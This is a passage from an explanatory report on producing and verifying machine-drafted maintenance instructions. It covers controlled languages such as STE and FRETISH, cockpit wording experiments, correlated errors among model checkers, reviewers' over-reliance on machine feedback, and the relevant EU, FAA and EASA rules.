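In the original, both conditions must hold, but in the split version either one is enough. The result may only be some unnecessary work on a cold night. But if "When the pump is off and the gauge shows zero, loosen the bolts" were split in the same way, the second instruction would be "When the gauge shows zero, loosen the bolts", which would let a mechanic loosen them with the pump running. STE permits the single sentence, which has 13 words. The danger arises when the conditions are longer and a model has to split the sentence to meet the 20-word limit.

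Weak links between statements probably matter most to beginners. Wang and Friginal cite research in which texts with few connections helped only readers who already knew the subject, because they could fill the gaps themselves. The nuclear engineers in Martel's study likewise understood familiar instructions without an explicit "if".

### Messages without grammar

Some safety languages also drop articles, verbs and sentence structure. An Airbus cockpit display can show "Engine.....off" instead of "Turn off the engine". Screens used to have little room, and designers expected shorter messages to be quicker to read.

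An early experiment found the opposite for speech. According to Jahchan and colleagues, Carol Simpson gave pilots synthesized voice warnings at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1976, either as two words or as a full sentence. Pilots responded about one second sooner to the sentences, although these took longer to play, and the key words were about 20% more intelligible in the sentences. In a parallel NASA study, Sandra Hart found that sentences seemed to take less attention to understand.

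Grammar may not explain the whole gain from full sentences. One pair compared "fuel low" with "The fuel pressure is low", which also adds the word "pressure". Pilots also said that the small words gave them time to take in the important ones. That could help listeners more than readers, because listeners cannot go back.

In *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Improve Human Comprehension?*, Jahchan (2019) ran three experiments comparing written messages in the coded style of the current cockpit language with messages in a more natural style. Airbus initiated the research.

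| Experiment | People | Task | Time allowed | Accuracy with natural wording | Speed with natural wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | Decide whether a picture matches a message | Short | No reliable difference | Faster |
| 2 | 29 | The same | Longer | No reliable difference | No reliable difference overall |
| 3, urgent phase | 140 | Carry out a command on a touchscreen | Short | Better | Faster |
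| 3, calm phase | The same 140 | The same | Three times as long | Better | Slower |

Jahchan and three co-authors describe the first experiment in the *Seventh International Workshop on Controlled Natural Language* (Special Interest Group on Controlled Natural Language, 2021). The messages were about everyday things such as parking spaces, so that people without aviation training could take part. The median response took 1,944 milliseconds with natural wording and 2,030 with coded wording, a gain of only about 4% for natural wording. The gain came from the harder cases, in which the picture nearly matched the message and the medians were 1,928 and 2,241 milliseconds.

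The third experiment is closer to cockpit work because participants had to act on the message using a simplified panel of aircraft controls. They made fewer errors with "Turn off engine 1" than with the coded form, whether or not they were in a hurry. When they had plenty of time, they took longer over the natural commands, perhaps because there was more to read.

Much of the trouble with the coded form is that the same message can be a command or a report. "Engine 1.....On" may mean that the pilot should turn the engine on or that the engine is running. Participants understood coded messages significantly better as reports than as commands, while natural wording worked equally well for both. People who knew the Airbus language well tended to prefer the coded form, but natural wording improved their accuracy even more than it improved other people's.

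Real cockpit messages also use color to show that a pilot must act. The experiments left color out, so they probably exaggerate the ambiguity. Jahchan had few test pilots and warns that the results may not apply to other controlled languages. The results are not an argument against STE, which requires complete sentences, but they do apply, more loosely, to records, where "Threads: No oil" could be an instruction to the mechanic or an inspector's finding that the threads are dry.

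### What FRETISH cannot express directly

A formal language also cannot express some kinds of statement. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* lists event counting, complex dependence on past events, structural constraints and optimization among the things engineers cannot state directly in FRETISH. Engineers often get around these limits with auxiliary variables, extra names that stand for whatever the language cannot express. The table applies some known limits to invented rules for the pump.

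| Rule in English | What FRETISH lacks | Usual or possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a bolt after you tighten it five times | A way to count events | `tighten_count`, which other software must update |
| Every bolt must be tight | A word for "every" | One name per bolt, or a single name such as `all_bolts_tight` |
| After you start the pump, do a check for leaks between minute 5 and minute 10 | A time window that starts later than the trigger | One sentence forbidding the check for 5 minutes and one requiring it within 10 |
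| Change from repair mode to test mode | A built-in way to state a change of mode | A variable that holds the current mode |
| Use the shortest bolt that fits | A way to ask for the best option | `shortest_bolt_used`, which somebody must judge |

The substitutes can change the rule. The two sentences about leaks forbid an extra check in minute 3, which the English allows.

They also move part of the rule out of the checked text. For the bolts, an engineer could write "Whenever tighten_count >= 5 Mechanic shall immediately satisfy bolt_replaced", and FRET would translate this exactly. But the sentence does not define the count. Another program has to add one each time a mechanic tightens the bolt and reset the count when a new bolt goes in. If that program also resets the count whenever somebody merely removes the bolt, the count may never reach five. The same bolt could then stay in use for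 years while the software reported that every procedure obeyed the rule.

These gaps are common in practice. Farrell and colleagues needed auxiliary variables in 7 of the 28 requirements for an inspection rover, and in the engine controller project they used a naming convention to stand for "all sensors". In a lung ventilator project, they wrote 121 of 142 requirements in FRETISH and reported that they could not express some of the requirements in it.

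Mavridou and colleagues tried to express 391 published requirements involving probabilities in their extended version and succeeded with 334, about 85%. Of the 57 failures, 44 came from limits on expressing time that the extension inherited from the original language, such as its inability to express time windows that do not start at zero. The requirements came mostly from research on software and machines. Maintenance prose would probably be harder to express because it includes reasons and hedges.

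### Remarks, dictionaries and explanations

Designers usually deal with missing content by leaving an opening for ordinary language, and each opening makes some of the text harder to check.

The simplest way to say what a controlled language can't is to use free text. Digital NOTAMs have free-text notes, and the FAA's air traffic language, which has more than 300 fixed sentence patterns, lets controllers use plain English when no pattern fits. Kuhn gives the FAA's language a 1 for expressiveness, but a controller can still warn a pilot about anything. A program can copy free text but can hardly check it. In the runway example, the equipment that stayed until 20:00 appeared only in a note, so the software treated the hazard as over at 18:00.

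Company dictionaries let STE describe any machine, but a checker accepts each added term regardless of its meaning, so the quality of the check depends on whoever maintains the list. If a company adds "bleed" as a technical verb for brakes, the checker may also accept "bleed the hydraulic pressure" where the source record has "release". The text then no longer uses one word for each action, and a program that compares verbs needs a list of synonyms again.

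Explanatory text can preserve the reasons. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes how researchers on the engine controller project recorded their reasons for each change beside the FRETISH requirement. The sentence about overstretched bolts could likewise stand beside the pump's formal rule. But the solver processes only the rule. If an engineer later changes the torque in the rule to 50 Nm and forgets to update the explanation, the two will no longer match, and no logical check will detect the mismatch.

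All of this text can be at least partly checked. A company can require remarks and explanations to be in STE, and a program can compare the numbers in them with the record. A language model can look for missing conditions, as Oksanen's checker did in farm machinery manuals. These checks raise more false alarms than a lookup in a fixed field, and they miss some errors, so a company should track how much information writers put in the free-text openings. If most warnings are in the remarks, the structured part covers only the routine facts, which were already the easiest to check.

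### A warning that does not fit

One objection to narrow languages is that a model will drop any warning the language cannot express. Constrained decoding makes this worse. For example, if the form for a runway closure had no notes field, a model filling it in from an email that mentioned the equipment might have nowhere to include that detail.

Without constrained decoding, the model might add a warning about the equipment after the last field. This would break the format, so a conformance check would reject the output and a person would probably see the warning. Constrained decoding limits the model to the permitted fields, so the record passes the check with no sign that something is missing.

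Comparing several drafts would not help either, because every draft omits a warning that the form has no place for. A model that writes freely may omit the warning from one draft but include it in another, so comparing them could reveal the omission.

The usual reply is that a form can record what the language cannot express. It can include a value for "cannot express this", such as the XX code in NOTAMs, or a list where the model must put every statement it could not place. Farrell and colleagues in effect did this by hand when they reported that some ventilator requirements would not fit. An engineer who sees such a gap can write the warning as a remark or extend the language.

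This works only if a person or a tool notices the misfit, and people sometimes miss it. In the dressing-robot project, the two requirements about the user's voice became one FRETISH sentence despite the experts' checks. A flag would not have helped, because the translation appeared to have succeeded.

Software can catch some of these cases. Chakraborty and colleagues searched for identical FRETISH sentences and found three that occurred in more than one category of requirement, including the one about the user's voice. A company could send every such match to a reviewer. Some would be harmless, like the two collision hazards that needed the same response, but a reviewer with both originals could tell which.

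A program could also number every statement in the source and reject the output unless each number appears either beside a controlled sentence or on the list of things left out. This would catch a warning the model skipped, unless the model put that warning's number beside an unrelated sentence. Nobody seems to have published a test of how reliably models use such a list.

The objection is therefore strongest against forms that have no place for statements that don't fit their fields. A form with a compulsory list of such statements answers much of it, but a statement that fits a field only in part can still lose some of its meaning. If a model turns the note about dry threads into "Threads: No oil", the field is right, the value is permitted and the note's number has a match, so the program would report nothing missing even though the storage exception has been lost.

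## What is left for human reviewers and regulators?

A form can record "Threads: No oil", omit the exception for storage and still pass every automatic check. Someone who knows the pump has to notice the omission. Few people have that knowledge, so a company should reserve their time for decisions that no program can make.

### One instruction from record to release

Suppose the manufacturer applies every kind of check to the pump instruction.

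| Stage | What a program can settle | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer fills in the source record | Every field has a value, the torque has a unit, the part number exists | Whether the values suit this version of the pump |
| Conformance check on the model's draft | Sentence length, permitted words | Whether each word has its approved meaning |
| Faithfulness check | Numbers, units, part numbers, verbs and "not", in fixed sentence patterns | Whether free-text remarks keep their meaning |
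| Logic check | Whether the steps break a stated safety rule | Whether the rules cover the real dangers |
| Technical review | Whether a required heading is empty | Whether a step is missing or a warning too weak |
| Trial on a pump | Nothing | Whether a mechanic can do the job from the text |
| Release | Whether the published file is identical to the approved one | Whether to accept responsibility for it |

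The first row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the manufacturer changes from steel to aluminium covers at serial number 3000, and the new covers need only 30 Nm. The old record is still complete, and a text that specifies 45 Nm still matches it. A program can choose between two records if somebody has entered the serial numbers for each, but an engineer has to realize that the new cover needs a different torque.

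A missing step, such as the leak test that the pump record lacks, poses the same problem. A program can point out an empty heading, but for some jobs an empty heading is correct. Once an engineer decides that every job that opens a hydraulic part must end with a leak test, the company can make this a rule that a program can enforce.

Reviewers need the most knowledge to check warnings. A program can confirm that a warning has the right label, comes before the step and gives a reason. The warning in the STE version of the pump instruction passes all three checks: "If pressurized oil touches your skin, injuries can occur." But oil from a small high-pressure leak can go through the skin and leave a wound that looks trivial but needs urgent surgery. A hydraulics engineer would probably reject "touches" as too mild, but nothing in the record or the writing rules would cause a program to flag it.

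### Two checks that miss the same errors

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 10%, and the second check has added nothing. In between, the share that both miss is

```
m² + r × m × (1 − m)
```

where m is the share that each check misses and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m = 0.1:

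| Correlation | Errors that both checks miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 3 |
| 0.56 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 |

The two middle values come from language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing between answers is a different task from finding a wrong torque, so the table shows only how much correlation can matter.

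Buying the second model from another company may therefore not be enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from one developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the developer hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within Google's Gemini family.

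A checker of a different design can still make the same mistakes. Decision models give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares one, Jev, with three fast language models on grading tasks. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

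*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the experiment closest to checking a manual. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Reviewers received only the finished piece. A review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

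Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 (94 × 86 / 150) expected if their misses had been independent. These totals are rough because software matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and stronger models have appeared since. Four of the reviewers found 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of missing functions, the error type closest to a missing step.

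Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, whether people or AI agents write them. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Redundancy still helped, as a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

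Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. A drafter and a checker may likewise make the same mistake when they both read an engineer's vague note. Writing the source in a controlled language would remove one cause of shared error, though nobody seems to have measured how much this would reduce such errors.

The best check on a language model is one that works differently from the model. In Oksanen's study, a simple program caught the unit errors that the trained checker missed. But such a program loses its independence if one model both fills in the record from the engineer's notes and drafts the text from that record. If the model misreads 45 as 54, both the record and the text will contain 54 and the comparison will pass. Asking a model the same question in several wordings does not solve this, because a shared error that is internally consistent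 produces no contradictions, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows.

### How reviewers use machine feedback

A human reviewer can also lose independence by seeing the machine's opinion first. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied this with 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little Spanish. Each saw 20 English texts about COVID-19 with machine translations into Spanish, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Half of the translations were safe. Participants decided once without help and again with one of four randomly assigned kinds of feedback.

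- Highlights marked suspected errors in the Spanish text.
- A language model explained in a few sentences how good the translation was.
- A back-translation showed the Spanish text in English again.
- A table listed questions about the content, with one answer from the original and one from the back-translation.

The table below gives the results as percentages of decisions. The second column shows how often participants changed a right decision to a wrong one, which the researchers call over-reliance. The third shows how often they kept a wrong decision.

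| Feedback | Right after feedback | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64.7 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| Model's explanation | 69.3 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Back-translation | 71.6 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Questions and answers | 76.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |

The explanations misled people almost twice as often as back-translation did, although participants rated the two equally helpful. With about 18 people in each group, the gap is roughly 48 decisions versus 26 out of 360, so its exact size is uncertain. Explanations also corrected more wrong decisions than back-translation. They seem to have influenced people more in both directions, which helps only when the explanation is right. Oksanen's checker gives explanations like these and often quotes the wrong units. Oksanen warns that reviewers may also come to trust its "Same meaning." label and skim, but did not test how reviewers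 respond to it.

The question table did best overall, and it is easy to build from a source record. For the pump, a program could display the question "What is the torque?" with 45 Nm from the record beside 450 Nm from the text, without a language model. The reviewer would then compare two values instead of judging someone else's verdict.

The effort required to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. A review tool that lets reviewers accept a passage with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would therefore make them more likely to miss errors.

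Professional reviewers may do better than these volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found people relying too much on automation with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did work that matched their real jobs, the evidence of over-reliance was much weaker or absent. However, half of the translations in the study by Ki and colleagues were faulty. A reviewer of manuals may read a hundred sound passages for every bad one, and it is hard to stay alert when almost everything is right.

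Uniform text could make this worse or better. When every torque step has the same form, a reader can go straight to the number, but may also be more likely to skim. Oksanen cites a pilot study in which people trusted fluent but wrong translations more than awkward ones, though that study was about fluency, not uniformity. Nobody seems to have tested whether STE makes reviewers less alert.

A manufacturer could itself measure how well its reviewers catch errors. It could plant known errors in the batches they receive, count how many they find, and have a program remove any they miss before release. If reviewers found 18 of 20 planted errors in short batches and 12 of 20 in long ones, the company would know to shorten the batches.

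### What the rules demand of the manufacturer

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027. It requires manufacturers to supply instructions that are "clear, understandable and legible", in a language that users easily understand. Each member state decides which languages qualify. The manufacturer has the same duty whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

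The regulation also allows digital instructions. Heuer-James and Schmeling (2023) put this change first in their summary for technical writers in *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Users must be able to download and print the instructions, and the manufacturer must keep them online for the machine's expected lifetime and at least ten years. Buyers can ask for a free paper copy at the time of purchase, and machines for non-professional users must come with essential safety information on paper. A manufacturer can correct a digital manual quickly, but a mechanic may still be using an older saved copy.

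Companies can find guidance on producing such instructions in IEC/IEEE's *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), an international standard better known as IEC/IEEE 82079-1. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. It covers reviewing, editing and testing, and has a separate clause on the skills of translators. According to Oksanen, it recommends that competent persons review translations for technical and linguistic accuracy. Such a person is a translator who knows the product, speaks both languages well and is a native speaker of the target language. Oksanen found nothing on machine translation or automatic checking in this standard, the EU's machinery laws or ISO's standards for instruction handbooks.

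The standard's quality principles include correctness, completeness, consistency and minimalism. Controlled languages help most directly with consistency. Completeness and minimalism conflict, so a person has to decide whether an extra remark helps the mechanic or gets in the way. Fleischer explains in *Information for use of products* that, for consumer products, the evaluation should include a trial by people who have never used the product or its instructions. Such a trial can reveal a missing step that every reviewer filled in from memory.

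If the pump is part of an aircraft, aviation law applies instead of the Machinery Regulation, which excludes aeronautical products where aviation law already covers the same safety requirements. In the United States, the manufacturer of an airliner must prepare maintenance instructions that the FAA finds acceptable. The FAA formally approves only the section on airworthiness limitations, such as mandatory inspection intervals and replacement times for critical parts. The torque for a pump cover would normally be outside that section, so the manufacturer's own review is the main protection against a wrong value. Mechanics must follow the current manual or another method that the FAA accepts, so a wrong torque in the manual would carry legal weight.

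### How far guidance on AI reaches

European guidance on AI in aviation is still being developed. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA opened a consultation on the latest issue of its technical guidance, which covers more AI techniques.

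The clearest statement on tools is in a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. It covers AI tools that approved organizations use. These would seem to include a manufacturer's drafting model, although the paper does not list writing manuals among the uses. A tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if the company fully and independently verifies its output. If the company relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

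The paper does not define "independently", although the word's meaning matters a great deal for documents. Language models often share errors, so a second model's approval is weak grounds for calling a text independently verified. Using fixed rules to compare the text with the source record gives stronger grounds, but this check covers only what the record contains. EASA also says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

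The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and plans, mainly for AI in aircraft and their operation, but no requirements for machine-written manuals. Neither agency seems to have issued rules specifically for such documents. STEMG partly addresses this by advising that the human author remains responsible, but its advice is not binding.

The established standard for qualifying tools is DO-330, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It supports DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, so neither applies automatically to a maintenance manual. But DO-330 allows for use in other fields, and DO-178C's system for classifying tools fits documents well.

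| What the tool could do | Equivalent for a manual | Demands on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the product | A model that drafts the text | Highest |
| Miss an error, when a clean result replaces another check | A checker whose approval lets reviewers skip passages | Intermediate for the most critical software |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | A checker that works beside a full human review | Lowest |

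The same checker can therefore need more evidence when a company changes how it uses the results. If reviewers gradually stop reading passages marked "Same meaning", the checker moves from the last row to the middle one without anyone deciding that it should.

A program that compares torques is a good candidate for qualification, because its developers can state its rules in full and test each one. They can't describe a language model that completely, and each new version may behave differently. For now, a manufacturer that uses a language model to draft instructions will probably find it easier to verify every sentence than to qualify the model.
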